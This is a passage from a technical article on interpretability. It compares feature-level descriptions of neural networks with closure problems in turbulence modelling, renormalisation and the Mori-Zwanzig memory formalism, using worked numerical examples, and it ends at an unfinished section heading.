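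The learned maps worked on new examples of the same task, so a convincing test needs inputs of a different kind and a comparison with a randomly initialised network. If the same type of map also works on the random network, its success on the trained network is weak evidence about what the trained network learned.

Geiger, Harding and Icard cite one encouraging case from Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to find causal variables in language models. These variables helped predict how the models would behave on variants of a task, such as judging whether a price lies between two numbers when the currency changes.

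### Edits that worked as predicted

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They proposed that features for Texas lead to the answer "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento", as their feature-level explanation predicted. The experiment is close to an interchange intervention on one intermediate step.

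The Sacramento experiment tested only whether the rule predicted the word the model would choose. Many different activations in the later layers would lead to "Sacramento", so the rule could get the word right and still make large errors in predicting those layers. Farnik and colleagues measured the size of feature changes but left out the reconstruction error. A full test of causal closure would combine the two approaches by editing features in the original activations and comparing every next feature with the rule's prediction.

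In a more practical success, the AI model GPT-6 Astra edited the weights of a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to improve its mathematics. Astra found that the small model often got stuck repeating itself. It built a direction from short artificial texts with and without repetition, and used it to change some of the MLP weights. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the edit is equivalent to pushing activations along this fixed direction by an amount that depends linearly on the current activation.

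The small model's mathematics improved significantly, as expected if the direction controlled repetition and repetition was hurting the model's performance. But Wang and colleagues also found that a direction built from the artificial texts worked substantially better than one built from the model's own outputs. Two directions meant to isolate the same property can therefore have different effects, so a label such as "repetition" is not enough to predict what an edit will do.

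## Turbulence closure compared with feature-level description

Fluid dynamicists have worked on closure for about a century because nobody can follow every eddy in a turbulent flow. They describe the flow by averaged or smoothed velocities, and the detail they leave out affects how those velocities change, much as reconstruction error affects a network's next features. They try to predict the flow well even though their description isn't closed.

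### Why averaging leaves an unknown

Suppose friction slows the wind at a rate proportional to the square of its speed, so that $du/dt = -k u^2$. Averaging both sides over many gusts gives

$$\frac{d\langle u\rangle}{dt} = -k\langle u^2\rangle = -k\big(\langle u\rangle^2 + V\big),$$

where $V$ is the variance of the speed. The steady and gusty winds described earlier both averaged 10 metres per second, but $V$ was 0 for one and 25 for the other. The average speed does not determine $V$, so the equation isn't closed.

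The natural remedy is to treat $V$ as another variable and derive an equation for it:

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = -k\big(4\langle u\rangle V + 2T\big), \qquad T = \big\langle (u - \langle u\rangle)^3 \big\rangle .$$

This equation contains a new unknown, the third moment $T$. For example, suppose one wind blows at 5 and 15 for equal times, and another blows at 7.5 for 80% of the time and at 20 for the rest. Both have a mean of 10 and a variance of 25, but $T$ is 0 for the first and 187.5 for the second, so their variances fall at rates of $1{,}000k$ and $1{,}375k$. The equation for $T$ contains the fourth moment, and each later equation likewise contains the next higher moment.

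Real flows obey the Navier–Stokes equations. For an incompressible fluid of density 1, with velocity components $u_i$, pressure $p$ and viscosity $\nu$,

$$\partial_t u_i + \partial_j(u_i u_j) = -\partial_i p + \nu\,\partial_j\partial_j u_i ,$$

where a repeated index $j$ means a sum over the three directions. Write each velocity as a mean $U_i$ plus a fluctuation $u_i'$ and take the average. The linear terms keep their form, but the product leaves something extra:

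$$\partial_t U_i + \partial_j(U_i U_j) = -\partial_i P + \nu\,\partial_j\partial_j U_i - \partial_j R_{ij}, \qquad R_{ij} = \langle u_i' u_j' \rangle .$$

$R_{ij}$ is the Reynolds stress, the momentum carried by fluctuations. Near the ground, for example, downward gusts bring fast air and upward gusts remove slow air, so the mean wind loses momentum to the ground much faster than viscosity alone would allow. The Reynolds stress has six distinct entries, and an exact equation for them contains the third moments $\langle u_i' u_j' u_k' \rangle$, which have ten distinct entries, along with correlations between velocity and pressure.

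### Large-eddy simulation

Large-eddy simulation (LES) computes the large eddies and models only the effect of the small ones. A filter replaces the velocity at each point with a weighted average $\bar u$ over a window of width $\Delta$. Agdestein and Sanderse (2026), in *Approaching the optimal closure*, write the resulting unclosed term, the subgrid stress, as

$$\tau_{ij} = \overline{u_i u_j} - \bar u_i \bar u_j .$$

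If half the fluid in a window moves at 5 and half at 15, filtering and then squaring gives 100, while squaring and then filtering gives 125. The stress is the difference, 25. *Commutator-errors in large-eddy simulation* treats the stress as a commutator, which measures how much the order of two operations matters. For any dynamics $F$, *Neural Network for Subgrid Turbulence Modeling for Large Eddy Simulations* (2025) defines the closure term as $\overline{F(u)} - F(\bar u)$. This is the difference between the two routes in a two-route test when the second route applies the original dynamics to the coarse state.

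A closure model replaces $\tau_{ij}$ with a function of the filtered velocity. The oldest approach assumes that small eddies mix momentum as molecules do, only more strongly, and gives them an "eddy viscosity" $\nu_t$:

$$\tau_{ij} \approx -2\nu_t \bar S_{ij}, \qquad \bar S_{ij} = \tfrac12(\partial_j \bar u_i + \partial_i \bar u_j),$$

apart from a part that acts like pressure. In Joseph Smagorinsky's model of 1963,

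$$\nu_t = (C_s \Delta)^2\,|\bar S|, \qquad |\bar S| = \sqrt{2 \bar S_{ij}\bar S_{ij}} .$$

The small eddies therefore mix the fluid more strongly where the large eddies deform it faster, and a wider filter leaves more of the mixing to the model. $C_s$ is an adjustable constant.

Clark's gradient model approximates the stress itself, using the first term of a series expansion:

$$\tau_{ij} \approx \frac{\Delta^2}{12}\,\partial_k \bar u_i\,\partial_k \bar u_j .$$

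In one dimension, a velocity that rises with constant slope $a$ across a window of width $\Delta$ has a variance of $a^2\Delta^2/12$ within that window.

Different flows need different values of $C_s$. The dynamic procedure, which Germano and colleagues introduced in 1991, estimates the constant during the simulation by applying a second, wider filter. Suppose the velocities in four neighbouring cells are 4, 8, 10 and 18, and the simulation keeps only the averages of pairs, 6 and 14. The stresses within the two pairs are 4 and 16, with a mean of 10, and the stress over all four cells is 26. The simulation can't calculate any of these stresses from the averages, but it can calculate the difference between 26 and 10, because this equals the variance of 6 and 14, which is 16. If the same model with the same constant holds at both filter widths, the constant must have a value that makes the model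 reproduce this difference.

Later versions simplify the calculation. *Large eddy simulation of ocean mesoscale eddies* (2025) estimates two coefficients and uses the same filter for both steps. *A dynamic subgrid-scale modeling framework for large eddy simulation using approximate deconvolution* (2016) instead obtains the Smagorinsky constant by approximately undoing the filter.

### When energy flows from small to large

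Large eddies lose energy to small ones at the rate $-\tau_{ij}\bar S_{ij}$. In Smagorinsky's model this equals $\nu_t|\bar S|^2$, which is never negative. In real turbulence the flow can reverse locally, which is called backscatter. Detailed simulations show backscatter at almost as many points as forward transfer, even though the net flow is towards small eddies. *A Modified Smagorinsky Subgrid Scale Model for the Large Eddy Simulation* lists the lack of backscatter among the Smagorinsky model's main weaknesses.

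The dynamic procedure can represent backscatter by making the coefficient negative, but early simulations that did this became unstable. Engineers restored stability by averaging the coefficient over large regions or setting negative values to zero, which removes much of the backscatter. A similar conflict affects learned models. *Multiscale Convolutional Neural Networks for Subgrid-scale Modeling in Large-Eddy Simulation* (2025) describes a neural network that predicts more backscatter than an earlier one but is expected to be less stable than Smagorinsky's model in a running simulation.

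The same paper distinguishes two kinds of test. An *a priori* test gives the closure model perfect filtered data and checks its predicted stress. An *a posteriori* test runs the simulation with the model inside it, so each error alters the model's later inputs. A model can do well in the first test and still be inaccurate or unstable in the second. Feature-level rules face the same problem. Ameisen and colleagues' transcoders had small average errors, but the full replacement model built from them often predicted a different token than the original model did.

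### The best possible closure

Even a perfect closure model can't recover the true stress, because infinitely many detailed flows have the same filtered velocity, as *A Perspective on Machine Learning Methods in Turbulence Modelling* (2020) emphasises. The model with the smallest squared error predicts the average stress over all of these flows. *Optimal estimation for Large-Eddy Simulation of turbulence* calls the remaining error irreducible, since no model with the same inputs can do better. *Probabilistic data-driven turbulence closure modeling by assimilating statistics* (2024) describes an ideal LES built on the same conditional average. The best feature-level rule is also a conditional average of this kind.

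Agdestein and Sanderse measured how close learned models come to this limit. They trained three kinds of neural network to predict the stress at a point from the velocity gradient there. As the networks grew, all three levelled off at the same error, which matched a direct estimate of the irreducible error. The two designs with built-in symmetries reached it with 1/25 as many parameters as the third.

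A similar experiment could show why a feature-level rule fails. If the closure errors of several kinds of predictor levelled off at the same value as the predictors grew, the features would probably lack the information needed for a better prediction. If the errors kept falling, the rule would be the problem. Agdestein and Sanderse's limit applies only to models that use the gradient at one point. Adding inputs from neighbouring points could lower that limit, just as features at other token positions could improve a prediction in a transformer.

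Learned closures often work only in the conditions they were trained on. According to *Statistical machine learning tools for probabilistic closures of turbulence models* (2025), models trained directly on the variables of a simplified turbulence model can be expected to need retraining whenever the cutoff or the driving force changes. Agdestein and Sanderse reduced this problem by training at several viscosities and adding one input, $\Delta^2\|\nabla\bar u\|/\nu$, which compares the strength of the flow at the filter's scale with viscosity. Their models removed energy at about the right rate for viscosities and filter widths not used in training, and the changes partly corrected the models' errors on a different type of flow.

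*Coarse Graining with Neural Operators for Simulating Chaotic Systems* (2024) calls the design of closure models "more of an art than science". Stochastic closures draw the missing term at random from a suitable distribution instead of predicting its average. This can preserve realistic variation, though it can't recover what the small eddies were doing. Averaging over random small-scale motion can also change the form of the coarse equation. In *Multiscale model reduction for incompressible flows* (2022), the original equations contain only linear and quadratic terms, but the reduced ones also contain cubic terms. A rule for features might likewise need interactions that no single step of the network contains.

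### An adjusted bias as a closure model

The averaging argument also applies to a network layer. Suppose a ReLU receives a signal $\mu$ from the features in the rule, plus interference that the rule leaves out. If the interference is Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, independent of the signal, the average output is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{ReLU}(\mu + \sigma\xi)\big] = \mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma),$$

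where $\xi$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the standard normal density and cumulative probability. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, trace formulas like this back to at least 1999. At $\mu = 0$ the average is $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4\sigma$, because the ReLU removes the negative half of the noise and keeps the positive half. For $\sigma = 0.3$:

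| Signal | Output without interference | Average output with interference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| −0.3 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.325 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

A rule that ignores the interference but adds 0.12 to the ReLU's bias gives the right average output at zero signal. The adjusted bias acts as a closure model because it replaces the missing detail with its average effect. At a signal of 1, however, the rule's output would be 0.12 too high, so a better closure would vary the correction with the signal, as the formula does.

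The correction fixes the average output, but at zero signal individual outputs still vary with a standard deviation of about 0.18, and the correction removes only 32% of the mean squared error. The correction matters more if a later feature averages many outputs. Averaging 100 independent outputs reduces the random variation to about 0.018, but without the correction the rule's prediction would still be 0.12 too low.

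Interference may depend on the features in the rule. With random directions in 1,000 dimensions, 10 active features produce interference of about 0.1 and 90 produce about 0.3, so the correction at zero signal should rise from 0.04 to 0.12. A rule could account for this by counting the active features, much as Smagorinsky's model estimates the effect of the small eddies from the deformation of the large-scale flow.

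A more serious failure occurs when the interference correlates with a feature the rule keeps. Suppose feature A is active on half of all inputs, and the interference is $+0.3$ when A is active and $-0.3$ when it isn't. The mean is still zero and the standard deviation is still 0.3. But at zero signal the output is 0.3 with A and 0 without it, so the constant 0.12 is wrong every time. Adding a connection from A would make the rule exact. If the dictionary lacked A and none of its features helped to predict A, the best rule would output 0.15 at zero signal and be wrong by 0.15 every time.

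Language makes such correlations likely, because related features tend to occur together. In Prieto and colleagues' experiment, for instance, interference from "December" reinforced "Christmas", so treating it as independent noise would have discarded part of the signal. Interference can also grow, as it did when errors cascaded through the hand-coded rotation network. As in backscatter, omitted detail then drives the coarse variables, and a rule that assumes such detail always fades would miss this effect.

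### Moment closure in real networks

Two groups have applied this kind of averaging to entire networks. Fischer, René and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions*, follow the mean and covariance of the activations from layer to layer. A linear step transforms the two separately, but a nonlinearity mixes them. For a neuron with the activation function $z + \alpha z^2$, the mean output is

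$$\mu_y = \mu_z + \alpha\mu_z^2 + \alpha\Sigma_z ,$$

where $\mu_z$ and $\Sigma_z$ are the mean and variance of the neuron's input. The last term is the same kind of variance term that appeared in the equation for the wind.

An approximation that kept only means and covariances predicted the outputs of small networks well. Errors grew mildly with depth and were larger after training, but remained modest. In one version of the task, the two classes had the same mean and differed only in covariance, so the network could separate them only by turning that difference into a difference in mean output. A closure that gave both classes the same variance correction would have erased that difference.

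Wu and colleagues extend the method to higher cumulants, which measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian. For networks with random weights and $n$ neurons per layer, keeping cumulants up to order $K$ gives a mean squared error proportional to $1/n^K$, so the endless chain of moments can be cut off at order $K$ with a known error. At a width of 256, their best methods beat random sampling, given the same amount of computation, by a factor of about 1,000 for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 for four. With eight hidden layers, keeping four orders did worse than sampling.

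Dropping higher-order cumulants works because each neuron in a wide random network sums many weakly related inputs, which makes most of those cumulants small. But cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once remain large. When Wu and colleagues removed the parts of their method that handle these, the error stopped shrinking with width. Even in a random network, a term's order alone does not determine whether it can be dropped.

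Their guarantees cover only random networks. They suggest splitting a trained network's weights into structured and random parts, but leave this to future work. Both methods also predict averages over many inputs, whereas a feature-level rule has to predict what happens on one input. It would therefore need the average over only those activations that share that input's features.

### Matching the terms

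The definitions line up as follows:

| Turbulence | Network features |
|---|---|
| Detailed velocity $u$ | Activation $x$ |
| Filter | Dictionary encoder $E$ |
| Filter width | Dictionary size and sparsity |
| Filtered velocity $\bar u$ | Feature strengths $z$ |
| Small-scale velocity $u - \bar u$ | Left-out activation $r$ |
| Subgrid stress | Effect of $r$ on the next features, $E'(F(D(z)+r)) - E'(F(D(z)))$ |
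| Closure model | Correction to the rule that decodes $z$ and runs the layer |
| *A priori* test | Predicting one layer from features of true activations |
| *A posteriori* test | Running many layers from predicted features |

Greenspan and colleagues compare dictionary size with resolution in physics. The other pairings are analogies based on the definitions. The subgrid stress corresponds to the effect of the left-out activation on the next features, not to $r$ itself, because a large $r$ may have no effect on them and a small $r$ may have a large effect.

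The analogy is weaker for the filter. A filter is a linear average, so it leaves the linear terms of the fluid equations closed, and only the nonlinear product term needs a model. An SAE's encoder has thresholds, so even a linear layer can break closure, as stretching one coordinate did in the earlier example with four directions.

A fluid also obeys the same equation at every place and time, whereas each layer of a network has its own weights, so a constant fitted at layer 5 may be useless at layer 6. This makes the dynamic procedure hard to apply to networks. A researcher could measure how the next features change when a small dictionary replaces a medium-sized one, and use the result to estimate what the medium-sized one omits. This would work only if the omissions had the same form at both sizes. The linear and nonlinear errors that Engels and colleagues measured changed differently as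 dictionaries grew, so one simple formula is unlikely to fit both kinds of error.

Features have no natural equivalent of an eddy's size. One could rank them by generality, frequency or variance, but these rankings may differ. "Starts with S" is more general than "short", but in a dictionary where the "short" feature has absorbed it, one needs the "short" feature to determine that the word starts with S.

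Networks are also trained, whereas nothing selects the small eddies in a fluid for their usefulness. Training can make later layers respond to a faint direction in the activations if that lowers the loss, and it can also make them insensitive to harmful interference. The part of an activation that a feature-level description leaves out may therefore matter more or less than its size suggests.

Engineers and interpretability researchers also want closure for different reasons. Engineers need it because simulating every eddy takes too much computation, so they can accept a closure they don't understand. *A Perspective on Machine Learning Methods in Turbulence Modelling*, for example, describes a learned model with about 500,000 parameters. Interpretability researchers can already compute the next activation exactly by running the network, so a closure model is useful to them only if it makes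 the computation easier to understand. Adding an opaque network to correct the features would largely defeat that purpose.

### Separation of scales and renormalisation

Closure is easiest when a wide gap separates the scales that a description keeps from those it discards. Air molecules travel less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre between collisions, while winds vary over metres or kilometres. Molecular motion therefore settles almost instantly into a state that the local flow determines, and its effect on the wind's momentum reduces to pressure and one constant, the viscosity. Turbulence has no such gap, because its eddies come in a continuous range of sizes. Eddies just below the filter width change almost as slowly as those just above it, so eddy viscosity is a cruder approximation than molecular viscosity, and the omitted eddies can also produce memory terms.

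Renormalisation is a family of methods for tracking how a description changes as fine detail is removed. Each step averages over some of the detail, then rescales what remains for comparison with the original. The interaction strengths, called couplings, change to account for the missing detail.

A row of magnetic spins is a case where this works exactly. Each spin is $+1$ or $-1$, and neighbours tend to align with a strength $K$, which gives them a correlation of $\tanh K$. Summing over all possible values of every second spin leaves a row of the same kind with a new strength $K'$, where

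$$\tanh K' = (\tanh K)^2 .$$

If neighbouring spins start with a correlation of 0.8, it falls to 0.64, 0.41 and 0.17 over three steps. By then, seven eighths of the spins are gone, and a single number captures their entire effect on the rest.

The result is usually more complicated. Greenspan and colleagues note that doing the same to a two-dimensional grid gives an exact description in which distant spins interact directly. Dropping these long-range interactions makes the description simpler but inexact. A feature-level rule involves a similar choice between keeping very many weak connections and accepting some error.

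Physicists classify couplings by how they change under repeated steps. A relevant coupling grows, an irrelevant one shrinks, and a marginal one stays about the same. After ten steps, a coupling that doubles at each step is 1,024 times larger, and one that halves is 1,024 times smaller. Systems that differ only in irrelevant couplings behave alike on large scales, which is why a few parameters can describe many different materials.

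### Renormalisation applied to interpretability

In a February 2026 agenda, Greenspan and colleagues, including Rosas, propose looking for the same kind of structure in neural networks. They report no experiments of their own and don't claim that networks can be renormalised in the strict sense used in physics.

They want a method that takes a set of features, a cutoff, and one or more behaviours to preserve within a stated error. It would return a smaller set of features, ranked by relevance, and a limit on how much the discarded features could affect those behaviours. Given the coarse description, no change confined to the discarded features would be able to alter the chosen behaviour by more than $\varepsilon$. This guarantee is less demanding than closure at every layer because it covers only the chosen behaviour, but it is stricter than a low average closure error because it also covers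 rare and adversarial changes.

One of their examples is feature splitting. As a dictionary grows, a "scientist" feature may split into features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer, much as things that look identical at a coarse resolution become distinct at a finer one. They caution that the true scale is probably more complicated than dictionary size. Leask and colleagues found that larger dictionaries also contained combinations of existing features, which supports this caution.

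The agenda calls for a toy model of how features combine and become coarser, similar to the one *Toy Models of Superposition* provided for interference. It also calls for a general tool, comparable to the SAE, for extracting descriptions at several resolutions from real models. Artificial data with a known hierarchy would let researchers check whether either one finds the right structure.

### Is there a gap between relevant and irrelevant features?

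The evidence for a gap comes mostly from spectra, which rank directions or functions by size. Activations have many directions in which they hardly vary. Kernels, which measure how similarly a network treats two inputs, sometimes have a few large eigenvalues followed by a sharp drop to a long tail of small ones. Greenspan and colleagues interpret these patterns as signs that a network treats much fine detail as noise.

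They also review a case where a parameter can absorb the detail. In a Gaussian process, a statistical model that describes some very wide networks, there are too few data to learn certain functions. Averaging over those functions changes only the model's noise level, and the resulting theory can predict how error falls with more data on many real data sets. This is a genuine use of renormalisation, but it concerns what a model can learn from its data, not which of its features affect the next layer.

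The spectra have a similar limitation. They show which directions have large variance, but closure depends on which directions later layers use. In the earlier example, two coordinates had variances of 99 and 1, and the next layer used only the one with variance 1. Greenspan and colleagues acknowledge this danger, using the physics term "dangerously irrelevant" for a feature that shrinks under coarse-graining but still affects large-scale behaviour. They also acknowledge that nobody has identified a natural scale for networks, and that even a coarse description of a network may need many features.

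Direct measurements of influence are less encouraging than the spectra. Turner and colleagues found no natural gap between effective and ineffective weights in their one-layer model. Their result concerns connections in one very small network, and features in a larger model could behave differently. Greenspan and colleagues suggest a more direct test, in which researchers disturb the supposedly irrelevant directions and measure whether the chosen behaviour stays within its error limit. Random disturbances would test the typical case, but a worst-case guarantee would also require searching for the most damaging ones.

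A coarse description can still be useful without a gap. Suppose that omitting the $k$-th most important feature adds $1/k^2$ to the squared error, and that these effects add up. Keeping 100 features would leave about 0.6% of the total error, and keeping 1,000 would leave about 0.06%. No cutoff stands out, but either might be accurate enough for a given purpose. Engineers similarly choose a filter width for large-eddy simulation based on the accuracy they need and the computation they have available, even though the eddies just above and below that width are almost the same size.

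## The Mori-Zwanzig formalism and memory across layers

When the eddies that a simulation omits fade slowly, the past state of the large eddies affects their future through the omitted ones. A closure model that uses only the present flow misses this effect. The Mori-Zwanzig formalism, which comes from statistical mechanics, is an exact method for removing variables from a set of equations. It shows how the influence of the removed variables reappears as memory, a dependence on the past values of the variables that remain.

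### Removing a variable

Suppose that pipes connect a main tank to a side tank. Every minute, a fifth of the water in the main tank flows into the side tank, and half of the water in the side tank flows back. Write $a_n$ and $b_n$ for the amounts in the main and side tanks after $n$ minutes. They follow equations of the form

$$a_{n+1} = A a_n + B b_n, \qquad b_{n+1} = C a_n + D b_n,$$

with $A = 0.8$, $B = 0.5$, $C = 0.2$ and $D = 0.5$.

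Now suppose that someone can measure only the main tank. Applying the equation for $b$ over and over gives

$$b_n = D^n b_0 + \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} D^k C\, a_{n-1-k},$$

and substituting this into the equation for $a$ removes the side tank:

$$a_{n+1} = \underbrace{A a_n}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} B D^k C\, a_{n-1-k}}_{\text{memory}} + \underbrace{B D^n b_0}_{\text{unknown start}} .$$

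The coefficient $BD^kC$, called the memory kernel, accounts for water that leaves the main tank ($C$), stays in the side tank for $k$ further minutes ($D^k$) and returns ($B$). *Data-Driven Mori-Zwanzig* (2023) describes the memory kernel as an "echo" of the measured variables. The derivation also works if $a$ and $b$ are long lists of numbers and $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ are matrices.

For the tanks, the kernel is 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on. If the main tank starts with 100 litres and the side tank is empty, the main tank holds 80 litres after one minute and 74 after two. The formula gives the next level as

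$$0.8 \times 74 + 0.1 \times 80 + 0.05 \times 100 = 72.2 .$$

The direct term alone would give 59.2. If the side tank had started with 40 litres, the last term would have added 20 litres in the first minute, 10 in the second and 5 in the third.

Raising $D$ to 0.95 makes the kernel 0.1, 0.095, 0.090 and so on, and it is still 0.06 at $k = 10$. (Real tanks could not do this, because $B$ and $D$ would sum to more than 1, which would create water.) The first three coefficients make up 87.5% of the kernel's total when $D = 0.5$ but 14% when $D = 0.95$, where reaching 87.5% takes 41 coefficients.

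A rule can therefore omit the history of $a$ in two situations. If $B$ or $C$ is close to zero, the discarded variable is weakly coupled and the memory term is small. If $D$ is small, the effect of past values on the discarded variable fades quickly, and $a$ may barely change in that time. A larger direct coefficient can then replace the memory term. The tank kernel sums to 0.2, so the adjusted coefficient is $0.8 + 0.2 = 1$, which correctly predicts that the main tank will stay at about 71.4 litres once it has settled there.

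### The general equation

For nonlinear systems, the formalism follows functions of the state instead of the state itself. Let $\psi$ be a quantity to track, such as the level of a tank. The operator $\mathcal{L}$ turns $\psi$ into its rate of change under the full dynamics, and $U_t = e^{t\mathcal{L}}$ turns $\psi$ into its value at time $t$. $\mathcal{L}$ is linear even when the system isn't, because doubling a function also doubles its rate of change.

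A projection operator $\mathcal{P}$ replaces any function of the full state with a function of the kept variables, and $\mathcal{Q} = \mathcal{I} - \mathcal{P}$ gives the remainder. Wang, Benner and Heiland (2026), in *Partial Observation of Linear Systems with the Mori-Zwanzig Formalism*, derive an equation that takes this form:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,U_t\psi = \underbrace{U_t\,\mathcal{PL}\psi}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\int_0^t U_{t-s}\,\mathcal{PL}F_s\,ds}_{\text{memory}} + \underbrace{F_t}_{\text{noise}}, \qquad F_s = e^{s\mathcal{QL}}\,\mathcal{QL}\psi .$$

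The direct term is also called the Markovian term. The noise term corresponds to the side tank's unknown initial state. It can be deterministic, but physicists usually model it as random because they cannot measure the initial value of every discarded variable. For a linear system, Wang and colleagues obtain a kernel that is $B e^{sD} C$ in the tank notation, the continuous-time counterpart of $BD^kC$.

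The equation is exact because its derivation only splits terms and substitutes one expression into another. It is hard to use because it contains $F_s$, which describes how the part outside the projection would evolve by itself. As Wang and colleagues note, computing this "orthogonal dynamics" typically requires solving the full high-dimensional system, which removing variables was meant to avoid.

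It is unclear how much of the formalism depends on physics. *Mori-Zwanzig Formalisms* (2021), a notebook entry, cites a 1967 derivation by Philip Pechukas that reaches the same form of equation by assuming only that the tracked quantity is statistically stationary and changes smoothly. That makes it reasonable to try the formalism outside physics, although the layers of a network aren't stationary, since each has its own weights.

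### What counts as memory depends on the projection

The projection that Wang and colleagues use sets the discarded variables to zero. *Stabilizing PDE--ML coupled systems* (2025) also describes a projection that replaces a function with its average given the kept variables. If side tanks hold on average 0.4 times as much as their main tanks, as they do once the levels have settled, the averaging projection gives a direct coefficient of $0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 1$. The remainder is the difference between the side tank's actual content and this average. It shrinks to 0.3 of its size every minute and never depends on the main tank's past.

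A third option is to keep the last two readings of the main tank. Two readings are enough to work out what the side tank held, which gives the exact rule $a_{n+1} = 1.3a_n - 0.3a_{n-1}$. All three approaches predict the same level for the third minute:

| Treatment of the side tank | Direct | Memory | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 59.2 | 13 | 0 | 72.2 |
| Set to 0.4 times the main tank | 74 | 0 | −1.8 | 72.2 |
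| Inferred from the last two readings | 72.2 | 0 | 0 | 72.2 |

The size of the memory term therefore depends on more than the tanks. The noise term can be predictable, since the main tank's history determines the −1.8 in the middle row.

The choice of what to track also matters. The total amount of water in the two tanks never changes, so tracking the total requires neither memory nor noise. *KoopCell* (2026), which models how cells develop, gives the general condition. Linear reduced dynamics are exact if the dynamics turn every combination of the tracked quantities into another such combination.

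Memory and noise are also related. In the tank formula, both contain the factor $BD^k$ because echoes and leftover water return through the same pipe. *Data-driven Mori-Zwanzig modeling of Lagrangian particle dynamics in turbulent flows* (2025) calls the general version of this relation essential and says that modellers often overlook it. A model that fits the memory and then adds unrelated random noise may violate this relation.

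### Learning the memory from data

Since the exact kernel is usually out of reach, researchers estimate it from recorded trajectories. The usual model for a list of measured quantities $g_n$ is

$$g_{n+1} = \Omega_0\, g_n + \Omega_1\, g_{n-1} + \dots + \Omega_K\, g_{n-K} + W_n ,$$

where the matrices $\Omega_k$ come from the data, $K$ is the number of past steps that the model uses, and $W_n$ is the noise. Regression can also serve as the projection, in which case neural networks can replace the matrices.

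*A Renormalization-Group Hierarchy of Stochastic Effective Dynamics Learned through Path Integrals* (2026) shows that simulating a system can require memory once small-scale detail is removed. It uses Lorenz-96, a simple system of equations often used as a test case for weather prediction. At full resolution, a learned model simulated the system accurately from one time step of input. After the small scales were removed, a model with one step of input produced monotonous patterns, and reproducing the large-scale changes required a longer history. A feature-level test could use the same design, with a smaller dictionary in place of a coarser resolution.

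Keeping more variables can shorten the memory. *Machine learning kinetics from molecular dynamics data* (2026) reviews models of moving molecules that track many states or functions at once. These models retain most of the slow motion, so what they discard fades quickly. In a study of how pairs of insulin molecules separate, a single memory term was enough. But *Physics-informed traditional and generative Mori-Zwanzig-reduced models for multiscale systems* (2026) finds that better approximations of the kernel become important as the prediction time grows. It also reports that drawing the memory's effect at random from a learned distribution gives smaller errors than leaving memory out.

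A long memory doesn't require a long list of past states. *Discrete-time reduced-order modeling of multiscale turbulent systems* (2026) adds hidden variables that the model updates along with the measured ones. It first fits a rule that uses only the present state $x_t$ and records the error $r_t$ that the rule leaves. It then models the next error as

$$r_{t+1} = \mathbf{A}x_t + \mathbf{B}r_t + e_t ,$$

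where $e_t$ is a smaller error that can be modelled in the same way or treated as noise. This amounts to rebuilding a side tank from its effects on the main one. If $D$ were 0.95, one such variable would do the work of the 41 coefficients.

### Venturi and Li's formulation of deep learning

Venturi and Li (2022), in *The Mori-Zwanzig formulation of deep learning*, treat a network's layers as time steps. Most of their analysis concerns networks that add random noise after each layer:

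$$X_{n+1} = F_n(X_n) + \xi_n .$$

They assume that the noise vectors $\xi_n$ are independent of one another and of all activations up to that point, so the next activation depends on the past only through the present one. Their version of the formalism lets the rule and the projection differ between layers, whereas earlier discrete versions assumed the same rule at every step.

They don't apply the projection to the activations themselves. One version of their equation carries the probability distribution of the activations forward through the network. The version they analyse in detail carries an expected output backward. Let $q_n(x)$ be the average output of the network if its activation is $x$ with $n$ layers still to go. A linear operator $\mathcal{G}$ turns $q_n$ into $q_{n+1}$ by averaging over the noise in one more layer. Splitting each function with $\mathcal{P}$ and $\mathcal{Q}$,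 which may differ from layer to layer, gives

$$q_{n+1} = \mathcal{G}\,\mathcal{P} q_n + \mathcal{G}\,\Phi(n,0)\,\mathcal{Q} q_0 + \mathcal{G}\sum_{m=0}^{n-1}\Phi(n,m)\,\mathcal{P} q_m ,$$

where the three terms are again direct, noise and memory. $\Phi(n,m)$ applies $\mathcal{G}$ and then $\mathcal{Q}$ once for each layer from $m$ to $n$, and so plays the role of $D^k$.

Memory fades if each application of $\mathcal{QG}$ shrinks every function by at least a fixed factor. If the squared size of $\mathcal{QG}$ is at most $\kappa$, with $\kappa < 1$, then the squared size of $\Phi(n,0)$ is at most $\kappa^n$. With $\kappa = 0.01$, its size falls at least tenfold per layer. Venturi and Li prove that memory fades in this way for any weights if the noise is spread widely enough relative to the range of possible activations.

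The proof needs very large noise. The networks use the tanh function, which keeps each neuron's output between −1 and 1 before the noise is added. If the noise is uniform between $-b$ and $b$ and the layers are wide, $b$ has to be about 0.5 after the first layer, 1.5 after the second and 9.5 after the tenth. Noise that large would swamp the signal, and the network would forget nearly everything, including its discarded variables. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a particular trained network might forget its discarded variables with much less noise, or with none.

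Venturi and Li say that unrestricted training of ordinary networks without noise does not guarantee a small memory term, but they show that small weights can produce one. They trained a two-layer network with 20 neurons per layer to fit a wavy curve while keeping the second layer's weights small. Their projection kept only the constant and linear parts of a function, and the part it discarded was less than a thousandth the size of the original output function. The second layer was so nearly linear that it could be folded into the output weights, which would cut the number of parameters from 480 to 61.

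In this example, "memory" means the contribution of a layer's nonlinearity, and a network without memory is equivalent to a shallower one. This is different from whether the features at layer 10 depend on those at layer 5. The detailed analysis also runs backward from the output, so its memory terms connect a layer to the layers after it. Venturi and Li expect similar results for the forward version, but those would still describe probability distributions rather than the features present on one input.

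### Later work on networks

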